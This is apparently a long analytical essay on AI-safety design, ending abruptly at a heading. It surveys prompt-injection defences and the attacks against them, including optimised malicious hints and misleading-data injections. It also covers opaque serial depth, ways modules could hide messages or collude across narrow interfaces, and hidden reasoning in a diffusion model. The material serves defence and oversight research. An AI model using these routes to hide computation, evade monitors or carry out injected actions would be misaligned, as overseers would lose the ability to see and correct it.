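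Some tasks can't be done without a message from the reader. An agent that fixes software bugs has to learn something from the bug report, which anyone can write. In another test by Hu and colleagues, a privileged model that received nothing from the quarantined one fixed none of 232 bugs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers machine-checked proofs for a different approach, in which an agent that reads anything untrusted immediately and permanently loses the tools an injection could call. That approach wouldn't help with bug fixing either, because the agent must edit files after it learns about the bug.

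Jacob and colleagues designed their restricted types for such cases. Their quarantined model reads the bug report and explores a copy of the code. It returns a bug category from a list of about fifty, a rough estimate of the size of the repair, and a list of suspicious regions in the code. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". The model has to give a file number because a file name would be free text, and ordinary software converts the number back to the name. A separate planner, which never sees the report, then writes three repair plans in English. A judge that has seen the report picks one plan but may return only its number.

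Jacob and colleagues compared each of their three agents with an undefended version:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The types did not measurably reduce performance where the useful content fits into a score or a time slot. In bug fixing, where Jacob and colleagues think the wording of the report matters, the types reduced successes by about a third. The attack success rates of zero are limited evidence, because the experiments tried only one fixed attack text per agent. The design is a better reason to believe them, because it gives the attacker no field to write a command in.

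### The same width without the type

*Twin Agent*, which shares three researchers with the work on restricted types, comes close to isolating what the type contributes, because it limits the length of messages but not their content. An Explore Agent reads the bug report and follows what the acting agent, called the Safe Agent, has done. At each step, the Explore Agent may send the Safe Agent a hint of up to 100 characters in ordinary English. The idea is that helping with the next step takes little information, while persuading a strong model to abandon its task takes a lot. A detector also screens each hint for planted commands, and a reminder tells the Safe Agent not to treat hints as orders.

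With these hints the agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the 61.2% of an undefended agent, and no fixed attack succeeded. Hu and colleagues then tried attacks designed for the system. They used another language model to search for persuasive short hints, and planted text that told the Explore Agent to pass them on word for word. In single-step tests, the Explore Agent always passed them on. In full runs, at least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 tasks (4.7% of the 232). When Hu and colleagues repeated these 11 tasks five times each, none of the attacks worked, so the earlier successes were partly due to chance. They say the design offers no formal guarantee. Task success and risk both rose as they increased the limit on the hints from 50 to 200 characters.

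A typed message to the bug-fixing agent can be as wide as a hint. In a project with 4,096 files, none longer than 4,096 lines, each suspicious region takes 12 bits for the file, 3 for the role and 24 for the two line numbers. Seventeen regions would take 663 bits, while a hint of 100 printable characters holds at most 657. At about the same width, only the hint can contain a command. The hint can also describe the bug in words, which probably explains much of its advantage in bugs fixed. The comparison is rough because the two experiments, though both used GPT-5.2, used different selections from the same collection of bug reports.

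### Counting a Boolean as one bit

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). When the agent combines data, the result gets the most restrictive label of its parts, so a summary of an untrusted email is also untrusted. FIDES also adds the data's type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry, from Booleans (true-or-false values) through choices from a list up to free text.

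In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner queries a quarantined model to check for such a request and restricts the answer to a Boolean. If the answer is true, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The planner receives only one bit of untrusted data, and Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could allow this.

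Costa and colleagues did not test this suggestion. With its policies switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, while 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner without policies. But these runs left out constrained decoding, which Costa and colleagues found unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such agents, also notes that FIDES's evaluation did not use the exception for small types. The result is therefore evidence for hiding untrusted text and checking labels, but not for or against letting Booleans through. Costa and colleagues classify more than 40% of the banking and messaging tasks as requiring the planner to learn something from the data, so typed answers could have been useful in many of them.

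### A wrong value in the right format

All these designs except *Twin Agent* prevent an attacker's text from reaching the planner as an instruction, and *Twin Agent* makes it less likely. But a false value still passes through any of the types, like the dishonest review that comes through as a 9. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested this on CaMeL with attacks that planted misleading data instead of commands. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% against CaMeL's separation of planner and reader alone. CaMeL's normal policies lowered the rate only slightly, to 23.1%. Only a strict mode, which also tracks how values influence the plan's branches, lowered it to zero.

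A planner that writes its whole plan in advance has to include branches for several outcomes, and an attacker can exploit those branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes attacks on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The attacker changes what the screen shows so that the agent takes a branch the planner wrote for other circumstances, and the plan permits every action the agent then takes.

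Combining many inputs can limit the damage from a misleading one. Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent sees only the median score across a product's reviews, so a single dishonest review among many changes that score very little. The bug-fixing agent relies on a single report, so a misleading report can send it to the wrong file.

Girrens and Wang disagree with Costa and colleagues about whether a narrow type makes a value more trustworthy. In *SPA*, the quarantined model's output stays as untrusted as its input, whatever its format. Their example is an invoice with an attacker's account number, which the agent stores on Monday and pays on Tuesday. The number is well formed and does harm without any instruction. A bit count measures how many options the attacker can choose between, but not how much is at stake. A single bit is fairly harmless if it controls whether the agent drafts a reply,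 but may lose the full amount of an invoice if it controls whether the agent pays. *L3M* (2026), a system that lets a quarantined reader answer with one of three words, limits the influence of the page it reads to no more than $\log_2 3\approx1.6$ bits per call, but concedes that a "no" can still be wrong. The figure also assumes that timing and failures reveal nothing, and the protection disappears if the acting agent fetches the page itself.

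*SPA*'s stricter rule stopped every attack in its AgentDojo tests, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks consist of acting on information from outside. For example, someone who asks an agent to pay an invoice wants it to use the account number on the invoice.

*CapLite* (2026) applies a rule about origin only where a wrong value would do the most harm. For each tool that changes anything, it sorts the inputs into free text, dates and times, on-off and multiple-choice settings, and "authority" fields, which include everything else. Settings and authority fields may contain only values that appear in the user's own request. An outside audit of 25,452 test runs found no violation of this policy. Software can enforce a rule about origin as strictly as a rule about form, because it only has to compare the value with the request.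 The rule does not cover dates, so a false email could still cause the agent to move a meeting. It also prevents the agent from taking an account number from an invoice, even when the user wants it to.

Someone then has to vouch for the value. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, let the agent ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data before the planner reads it. If an email contains ten things to do, a single endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. Their agent, which builds on FIDES, needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions on AgentDojo. They also argue that the usual comparisons exaggerate how much such defences reduce what an agent can complete, because they compare a defended agent working without human help to an undefended agent that, in effect, has unlimited approval. An endorsement is only as good as the person's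 reading of the email, and it suits an office better than a warehouse, where nobody can endorse ten lists a second. The warehouse planner also gets its information about the floor only from the camera module, so a rule that excluded the camera's values would leave it with nothing to plan on.

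## What hidden computation is and how it can be measured

Width and type are properties of the messages a module sends, and hidden computation is the work the module does before sending them. The size of a message doesn't show how much work went into it. In chess, for example, a typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program needs about 5 bits to announce its move, whether it examined a hundred million positions or picked at random.

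Now suppose the program has two modules, one that proposes lines of play and one that judges them, and that they exchange latent vectors a thousand times before the program outputs a move. Their work forms a single chain that an observer can't follow at any point. If they exchanged positions and scores in ordinary chess notation, they might do just as much work, but the observer could see which lines the program considered and which it dropped. Advocates of narrow interfaces claim that they limit this unseen computation across modules. There can be a lot of it even when the messages are small. If the modules keep reporting in a form people understand, the amount can be small even when each module does a great deal of work.

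### Information that a receiver can use

If the program always plays the same move in the same position, its move contains no new information, in Shannon's sense, for someone who can see the board, because the position determines the move. A receiver with unlimited time could work the move out, but one with limited time may still learn a lot from seeing it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what the receiver is able to compute. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction rules available to the receiver. Each rule $f$ turns a message $x$ into a probability $f[x](y)$ for every possible value $y$ of the thing to be predicted. The receiver's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under its best rule, and the usable information is the amount by which the message reduces this uncertainty:

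$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\bigl[-\log_2 f[x](y)\bigr],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for receiving no message. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible rule, usable information is the same as mutual information.

Suppose a lamp in the warehouse has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The camera module sends the planner both positions, and these 2 bits determine whether the lamp is on. But if the planner can only give each switch a weight and add up the weights, its best prediction is fifty-fifty, and the usable information is zero. If the camera module instead computes whether the lamp is on and sends only that, the message shrinks to 1 bit and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

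Under the data processing inequality, processing data can't increase its mutual information with a prediction target, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted text. Anyone with unlimited computation could recover the original, so both versions have the same mutual information with the target. The encrypted version has almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code, and decrypting it makes more information usable.

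The warehouse planner still can't tell apart two scenes that produce the same list, but an interface's capacity doesn't limit how much computation a message can save its receiver. A 5-bit chess move can save the receiver a search through a hundred million positions, and one entry in the planner's list could contain the result of a very long calculation.

The definition also applies to the technician, who is another receiver with limited means. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a vector encoding something in a tangled form may hold a lot of information about it but little that the next module can use. Similarly, the same vector can be very informative to a planner trained on such vectors but almost useless to a person. A message's readability therefore depends on the reader and can't be measured by counting the message's bits.

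### Structure and apparent noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, divide what a limited observer finds in data into structure and noise. They consider all programs that run within a time limit $T$ and assign probabilities to the possible data $X$. The best program gives the shortest total description, counting both its own length $|P|$ and the bits needed to record the data with its help:

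$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Bigl\{|P|+\mathbb E\bigl[\log_2 1/P(X)\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

The length of this program is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The number of bits still needed to record the data is its time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer can't tell from noise. Both quantities depend on $T$, so the same data can be orderly to a fast observer and random to a slow one.

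Time-bounded entropy can be far higher than Shannon entropy. For example, a pseudorandom generator, the kind of program that ciphers rely on, might stretch a random 256-bit key into a million bits. The output has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, because the key determines the whole output. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a secure generator and an observer with realistic computing power and no key, the time-bounded entropy is close to the full million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. If the camera module hid messages in the order of the warehouse log's entries and disguised them with a key that the planner also held, no practical statistical test would distinguish that order from a random shuffle, though sorting the list would still remove the messages.

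Computation can also produce structure. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games, learned by playing against itself from the rules alone. Both the rules and the learning method have short descriptions, so classical measures imply that the trained network contains almost no information, even though it is large and plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues regard this as a failure of the classical measures, which seems right for a receiver with limited computing power. Their own measure, epiplexity, is still hard to measure precisely in practice. The simpler of their two estimation methods relies on a heuristic and uses the area between a network's training-error curve and its final error. Assuming that certain functions are hard to invert, they prove only that there is data whose epiplexity grows with the logarithm of its size. They see much faster growth in some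 natural data.

Usable information and epiplexity describe what a receiver can get out of data. They explain why a short message can matter a lot, but they don't measure how long the chain of computation behind it was or how much of that chain anyone could have followed.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a measure of chain length from complexity theory. They treat a computation as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs, and define its depth as the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Operations that can run side by side don't add to each other's depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. A sum of $n$ numbers has a depth of $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding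 up.

A network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function:

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{\text{circuits }C}\;\max_{\text{paths }P\text{ in }C}\mathrm{Length}(P).$$

Without the limit on size, a giant lookup table would make almost any computation look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally too hard, so researchers calculate the depth of a known circuit, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

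Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. A chatbot that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning does a very long computation, but a person can read each token, so its opaque serial depth is that of a single pass through the network.

The measure leaves out parallel work on purpose. Under widely believed conjectures, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps have no low-depth circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that one of them is planning in a standard mathematical model of decisions under uncertainty. A network with limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one pass, however wide it is. This theoretical result is about what happens as problems get larger, so we can't use it to work out which plans a particular network can make.

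Sheffield and colleagues, in the version that Redwood Research first published in September 2026, allow each operation to be any function of two 32-bit values and limit the circuit to $10^{26}$ operations. They give an approximation for a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models:

$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\bigr).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the latent vector for each token, and $S$ is the number of tokens in the input. The logarithms come from long sums. In each layer, three sums run over $d$ numbers and a fourth runs over a wider internal vector, usually of $4d$ numbers, where the factor of 4 adds 2 to the depth. The layer also compares tokens by summing over about 128 numbers (7 steps) and combines information from all $S$ tokens. The remaining operations take 8 steps, and $2+7+8=17$.

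A model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and an input of 131,072 tokens has logarithms of 13 and 17, so its depth is about $60\times(52+17+17)=5{,}160$. Doubling the length of the input adds 60 steps and doubling the width of the vectors adds 240, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. An engineer can therefore make such a model much larger without adding much depth, as long as most of the growth is in width.

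For Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the approximation gives 1,976, and Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954 from a layer-by-layer count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model, mainly because their rules count many operations as separate steps where Redwood's rules merge them into one. Figures for different models are therefore comparable only when calculated under the same rules. DeepMind's automatic calculator takes a few seconds per model but overestimates by about 28% relative to the hand counts.

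Under Redwood's rules, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised to find a closed one at more than twice that. They estimate that depth would grow by about 22% a year if current scaling continued, doubling every three to four years. They also show that OpenAI's assurance that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't rule out a large increase over the OpenAI models just before Astra. Those models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were.

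### Two modules and fifty exchanges

Opaque serial depth also applies to systems of several modules. Suppose the warehouse planner has a depth of 5,000 and the world model has a depth of 3,000. Before each decision, the planner sends the world model a query and the world model returns a result, 50 times in all. If every message is readable, the longest unseen path lies within one run of the planner, so the opaque serial depth is about 5,000. If no message is readable, the path runs through both modules 50 times, so the depth is $50\times(5{,}000+3{,}000)=400{,}000$.

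Making the questions readable can help a lot even if the replies aren't, because the longest path then runs only once through the world model and once through the planner, for a depth of 8,000. But readable messages are not enough if the planner keeps latent vectors as private notes from one exchange to the next. The path can then run through 50 successive states of the planner without using the interface, for a depth of 250,000. Text notes would not add to the depth. Neither would an ordinary language model's cache, because what an early layer stores there for one token can only feed later layers for the next.

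None of these figures depends on how many bits a message holds. An unreadable one-bit message joins two stretches of computation as completely as a million-bit one, although a single bit can carry hardly any unfinished work. Depth alone therefore exaggerates the danger of a very narrow interface, while a bit count alone can miss a long calculation behind a short message.

### What counts as readable

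The figure can change from 5,000 to 400,000 depending on which points count as readable, so most of the difficulty is in deciding which ones do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two kinds of evidence. One is whether people, or language models standing in for them, can answer questions about the computation from what passes through the point. The other is how training shaped the messages. A network that learned to imitate human writing should mostly use words as people do, though this becomes less likely as training adds other incentives.

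Sheffield and colleagues turn the argument about training into conditions that someone can check before training starts. In pre-training, the long first stage in which the network imitates existing material, it must have learned to produce something people understand at that point. Text, code, structured data and images all qualify. The network must not then gain new symbols, except a few with individually fixed meanings, such as an end-of-text marker. Engineers must not modify the network to treat its symbols as a different type of data, or let any error signal pass back through those symbols.

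These conditions exclude several ways of reasoning without words. In COCONUT, a method from Meta, the network feeds its last latent vector back in as its next input. With 1,000 such steps, the model of depth 5,160 would have an opaque serial depth of about 5.2 million. The full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 design, also fails the conditions because it carries latent vectors forward alongside its text. "Abstract chain of thought" uses only discrete tokens, but it adds new ones that training never ties to human language, so 1,000 of these tokens also multiply the depth by 1,000.

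The bits-only rule that Sheffield and colleagues consider as an alternative would treat abstract tokens differently. A new vocabulary of 65,536 symbols carries at most 16 bits per token, less than ordinary text from a larger vocabulary can carry, so a model using it would pass as easily as one that reasons in English. They call this unfortunate, but COCONUT would still fail, and they think methods like it may become useful at a smaller scale of training than abstract tokens. Learned codebooks like that of Liu and colleagues would also pass.

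The condition about types of data closes a loophole. Engineers could train a translator to turn latent vectors into long blocks of text and back with almost no loss, and place it between successive runs of a model. Every message would then consist of words, but the words would encode the vectors, and the system would work just as if it passed the vectors directly.

Text that meets all the conditions may still be illegible. If a model's reasoning becomes garbled in later training, Sheffield and colleagues still count it as readable, because otherwise nobody could calculate the depth in advance. They considered requiring legible text but weakly oppose it, since it would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look clean, possibly at the expense of its honesty. Another test, which also can't be run until the model exists, is to paraphrase the reasoning and see whether the model performs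 as well as before. A drop would suggest that the model was using something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, although paraphrasing can also harm performance for other reasons.

The two groups disagree about one borderline case, in which a model passes on a blend of several tokens, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count these blends as readable because they consist of ordinary tokens and the training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues do not, because such blends did not appear in pre-training and no word or sentence corresponds to them.

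By analogy, the warehouse list should qualify if the camera module learned its classes from photographs that people had labelled. It stops qualifying once joint training passes the robot's errors back through it, even though the list's width and form don't change.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a language model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, relies on blends of this kind. It starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and revises all of them together, up to 48 times, whereas most language models write one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for every position, a vector that blends the candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

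In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues calculated the model's depth under both assumptions. If the states between revisions are unreadable, the upper bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times the 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the corresponding ordinary model. If the states are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. These figures come from DeepMind's calculator, so they can exceed Redwood's figure of 17,000 for open models without contradicting it. The 608,016 figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which makes its depth about a third as large.

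To find out which assumption fits better, Engels and colleagues removed most of the detail from the blends by keeping only the tokens with a probability above 3% at each position and flattening the rest. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. They then examined the remaining tokens on 800 prompts from real conversations. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one. So the vectors seem mainly to carry guesses about the text to come.

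But guesses can affect the final answer without appearing in it. Engels and colleagues asked the model to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. In some runs, it first wrote the 3, used it to calculate the later terms, and only then replaced it. The digit was a necessary step in the calculation but did not appear in the answer. In another case, the model gave its answer before its reasoning, as instructed, and changed the answer from 9 to 8 after filling in the reasoning further along the canvas. A log of the revisions shows both events, but not how the model got from one version to the next, so understanding why an 8 replaced a 9 takes further work.

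DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 performed about equally in tests of how well a monitor can work out a model's behaviour from its written output. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers ran over several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another in the ordinary order. Engels and colleagues did not test monitoring within a single canvas, where most of the unusual reasoning would happen.

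Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless classify DiffusionGemma as a model of high depth, and doubt that tools for interpreting its vectors will keep up as models grow. Engels and colleagues also warn that the model's transparency may result from its particular training, and that extensive further training on outcomes could remove it. The experiments should count for more than the classification in deciding whether to trust the present model. But the classification is the safer guide when deciding whether to train a much larger model on the same plan, since nothing in the design forces the vectors to remain guesses about words.

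### What depth misses

A long path doesn't always give a model room to reason. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, repeats a small balancing calculation many times in every layer, which adds 200 steps per layer, or 12,200 over its 61 layers. Each calculation uses only 16 numbers and no learned weights, so Sheffield and colleagues attribute the model's high figure to a flaw in their definition. Without these steps, the longest remaining path is a quarter shorter.

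Depth can also stay almost the same when the amount of hidden computation rises sharply. For example, engineers might let a thousand copies of a model that already reasons at length in latent vectors exchange vectors instead of text. If the copies work side by side for the same length of time as before, the longest unseen chain hardly grows, because each copy already had one about as long. But a thousand separate unseen computations have become one that is a thousand times the size. Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture this change, and suggest also reporting the total number of operations in any group of models that communicate without readable tokens. Redwood Research mentions a related gap for shallower models, where sharing parts of a cache between agents could let them communicate in a worrying way while adding little depth.

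Even a sound count describes only what an architecture permits, and a model may use much less. It would be more direct to test what models can do when they aren't allowed to write down their reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues support such tests but see two problems with relying on them. First, a model that does badly may not have used its full ability, and training it to do so may teach it new abilities. Second, developers can run the tests only after building the model, whereas they can calculate depth from its design.

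### The disclosure proposal

In September 2026, Redwood Research proposed that AI companies report the approximate range of opaque serial depth across their most capable general-purpose models, with outside verification. The reports would also cover internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, because an architecture is easier to abandon at that stage. Companies could give each figure as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method, so that the figures are comparable. Verifiers could interview employees without seeing the architecture, and employees would have a way to report false statements to them.

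Besides relying on depth, under the proposal companies would publish what they know about how easily people can monitor their models. Ideally, they would train models to hide their reasoning or communications and see whether the models succeed. Outside experts would check the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months. Each company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky and how it weighs monitoring against performance.

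Interviews are a weaker check than inspecting the design, but a change from 5,000 to 400,000 would be hard to hide from every employee who might report it. The restriction to general-purpose models matters more for modular systems. The proposal would cover a language model that serves as a robot's planner, but probably not a specialised camera module or world model. If the planner exchanged latent vectors with them, a figure for the planner alone would leave out most of the path. However, Redwood Research suggests companies could calculate depth for a larger computation that includes messages between several models, which is the right figure for a modular robot.

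## The argument that narrow interfaces limit hidden computation, premise by premise

A figure for opaque serial depth depends on a judgement about which messages people can read. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a way to limit AI systems without this judgement. Drexler accepts that trained networks are opaque and may remain so, but argues that designers can still control what enters and leaves each part. The case for narrow interfaces builds on his idea and adds premises that are easier to dispute than his.

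### Bounding what nobody can read

Drexler starts from the premise that information missing from a network's inputs, in both training and use, will also be missing from its internal state and outputs. Inference can go beyond the inputs, but only to a limited extent. In Drexler's example, no system could work out the text of a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The limit also applies to groups of components, however they encode their messages, because "a component cannot transfer information that it does not have". If none of the warehouse robot's modules has ever had access to the staff's home addresses, no module can pass them to another, whether they exchange lists or latent vectors.

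The idea goes back to Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), which imagines that AI systems can already build better AI systems and that nobody understands the results. MDL stands for minimum description length, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Developers would have one of these systems build the smallest program that can still learn from teaching. The smallest learner would leave out vocabulary and biology, which take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later. It couldn't deduce them, since logic doesn't reveal the words of Chinese or Klingon. Developers would then make several copies and teach each one only what its speciality needs. Fixed interfaces would carry task descriptions in and results out, in notations such as mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. After each task, developers could restore a specialist to an earlier saved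 state, so that it kept nothing from the job.

Withholding information limits what a system can find out about the world, but limits how much it computes far less. Drexler expects the smallest learner to retain the kind of knowledge found in mathematics, logic and computer science, which is enough for a great deal of hidden computation. He also admits that when a system has samples of informal knowledge, it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much it could infer. A camera module trained on a million warehouse images may well have learned the staff's working hours, even if the training data included no timetable.

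In a later essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler relies more on how the parts work together. Some models propose plans, others criticise them, people choose, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps. The plans must be explicit so that these systems can interpret them as actions. *Role Architectures*, his essay on applying this scheme to language models, drew the objection that AIs talking in human language would begin to encode things no human reader would notice. An unsigned reply, apparently Drexler's, agrees and argues for accepting unreadable messages among the models that draft and test proposals, because ordinary language is insufficient for design work even among people. Under this scheme, a large hidden computation could run across the drafting modules, and their output would have to be readable only when they hand over a plan.

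Narrow channels also appear in his account of collusion, in which several AI systems secretly cooperate to deceive people. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) gives six conditions that tend to disrupt it:

- collusion would need many participants;
- a single defector can spoil it;
- the participants have different histories and objectives;
- they can communicate only through limited channels;
- each makes a single decision and can observe little of what the others do;
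- they lack shared knowledge of their situation.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's summary of two years of essays, shortens the list to adversarial roles, diverse training and constrained communication. Even with the narrowest interfaces, the warehouse robot does not meet most of the other conditions, because its three modules come from one manufacturer and none is designed to catch another's mistakes.

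### From limited information to limited computation

Drexler does not claim that narrow interfaces limit hidden computation across modules. That conclusion takes four premises:

1. Modules affect one another only through the declared interface.
2. The interface admits few bits, or few kinds of message.
3. Hidden computation spread across the modules would need to send more than that.
4. No single module can do the whole of the hidden computation alone.

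If all four premises are true, hidden computation can't grow beyond what fits inside one module or through the interface. Hardly any real system satisfies them completely, so the important questions are how close a designer can come and how much of the conclusion still holds where a premise fails.

### Routes around the interface

Modules usually share more than an interface, and any bits that pass between them by these side paths also count towards the total. Memory is the most obvious side path. A language model normally starts each conversation with the same weights and no record of earlier ones, but some jobs need lasting memory. *Role Architectures* gives the example of an engineering model that keeps adding designs to a library. One run of the model can then influence hundreds of later runs without sending them a message. Drexler proposes storing information in a form that lets people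 audit its source, contents and use, though he warns that this may be difficult and may reduce capability. In the 2015 report, he would keep nothing by default, but his more relaxed policy allows finished products in a standard notation, such as theorems, digital circuits and mechanical designs. Like sorting the warehouse list, using a standard notation removes choices that could carry other information.

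Training also connects modules. If the operator retrains the planner every night on the day's logs, the camera module's messages change the planner's weights. Drexler points out that digital systems keep memory physically distinct, which lets operators separate doing a task from learning from it. Freezing the weights therefore prevents these nightly changes, but it would not remove a private code that the modules learned in joint training before the robot went into service. Experiments on leakage test for such codes.

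Communication through the environment is harder to limit. The planner decides where the robot stops, and the camera module sees where that is. If the robot can wait in any of 1,024 cells of an empty bay without affecting its work, each stop can send 10 bits from the planner to the camera module. Engineers can't close this path, because the camera has to see the robot's surroundings, but they can narrow it. An ordinary program could move every stop to the nearest of four marked places, which would leave 2 bits per stop. Nobody can do the same for the internet. *Role Architectures* describes a scenario, which Drexler calls hypothetical with obvious irony, in which companies deploy systems that read web pages and give text to people, who may post it where the same systems will read it.

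A designer therefore can't make the declared interface the only route for information, but may be able to list the remaining routes and put a maximum on how much each can carry. This seems feasible for a robot in a closed warehouse but not for an agent with a web browser.

### Many small messages

Even the narrowest type doesn't limit the total information a module can get if it may keep asking questions, since twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one of more than a million possibilities. Two modules could also pass an unfinished calculation back and forth. The planner could encode an intermediate result in what looks like a candidate route, and the world model could return the next step in what looks like a prediction. Suppose each message holds 22 bits, and the modules make 50 exchanges per decision and ten decisions a second. Then 1,100 bits can travel each way per decision, and a calculation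 that had to move a million bits each way would take about a minute and a half.

Resets interrupt such a calculation. If the operator restores both modules to a saved state after every decision, no unfinished work survives inside them, and the calculation can use only 1,100 bits each way. With a reset every minute, it can use 660,000. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* treats something similar as ordinary good practice: developers who want stable results apply a fixed model to a series of problems, so that it decides each one without regard to the history.

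This works well for answering separate questions but badly for driving around a warehouse, where the planner has to remember a pallet that is now hidden behind a shelf. As a compromise, the planner could keep a list of ten objects in the usual format and lose its latent vectors at each reset. A hidden calculation could still store its intermediate results in this list, but they would all have to fit in 220 bits, and a false entry for any cell in view would contradict the next camera image.

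Sheffield and colleagues do not settle whether a tighter limit may favour denser encoding. Either way, the total between one reset and the next is still a firm maximum, as long as it includes anything the modules carry across the reset.

### Short messages and shared knowledge

Some joint calculations need a lot of communication. Communication complexity, a field the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded in 1979, is the study of how many bits two parties must exchange when each holds half of the input and their own calculations aren't counted. Suppose the camera module has a map of which of the 65,536 floor cells are occupied, and the planner has a map of the cells it intends to use. To find out whether any cell is on both maps, they must in the worst case exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of cells, even if they accept an occasional wrong answer. Making the modules larger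 or more capable doesn't reduce that number, so a narrow interface is a real obstacle to calculations like this one.

Now suppose the modules only need to check that they have the same map. Twenty bits are enough if both modules already have the same table of random numbers, so that neither has to send it. The table picks out 20 random sets of cells. For each set, the camera module sends one bit to indicate whether the number of occupied cells is odd or even, and the planner compares this with its own map. If the maps differ, each bit has a 50% chance of exposing the difference, so all 20 miss it about once in a million times.

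Shared knowledge can multiply the effect of a short message in the same way. If both modules hold the same 65,536 plans of 10,000 characters each, the 16 bits of a single cell field can select any one of them. Each plan is 80,000 bits long, 5,000 times the length of the message that selects it. Together the plans take up 655 megabytes, far less than the weights of a large language model. Two modules adapted from the same base model share much more than this, even though nobody gave them a list of plans, so the name of an algorithm is enough to specify the whole procedure.

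Two copies of one model that receive the same input can coordinate without exchanging any message, because each can work out what the other will do. Critics of Drexler's account of collusion similarly argue that systems much more capable than people might cooperate by predicting one another, however little they can communicate. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* rejects the view that such systems will inevitably collude. It proposes giving them different histories and opposing objectives, and training each on the information its own task needs, often leaving out information about general circumstances.

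However, Drexler's own *Role Architectures* suggests that distinct but similar roles may need only different prompts for the same model. This keeps the cost of adding roles low, but it also means that a proposer and its critic have the same weights and share nearly everything they have learned. Separately trained critics would share less with the proposer but would cost much more.

The multiplication does have a limit. Let $B$ stand for everything the receiver holds before the message arrives, including the shared store, and let $X$ be something only the sender has, such as today's scene or a plan it has just made. If the message $M$ is one of $N$ and no other route connects the modules, the receiver's action $A$ satisfies

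$$I(X;A\mid B)\le H(M\mid B)\le\log_2 N.$$

With 16 bits, the camera module can select one of 65,536 existing plans, but it can't convey an 80,000-bit plan that the planner neither has nor could work out for itself. Two copies that separately perform the same calculation get no further than one would. A narrow interface therefore limits how finely the sender can control the receiver, but the amount of work a message triggers depends on the receiver.

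### A planner inside the world model

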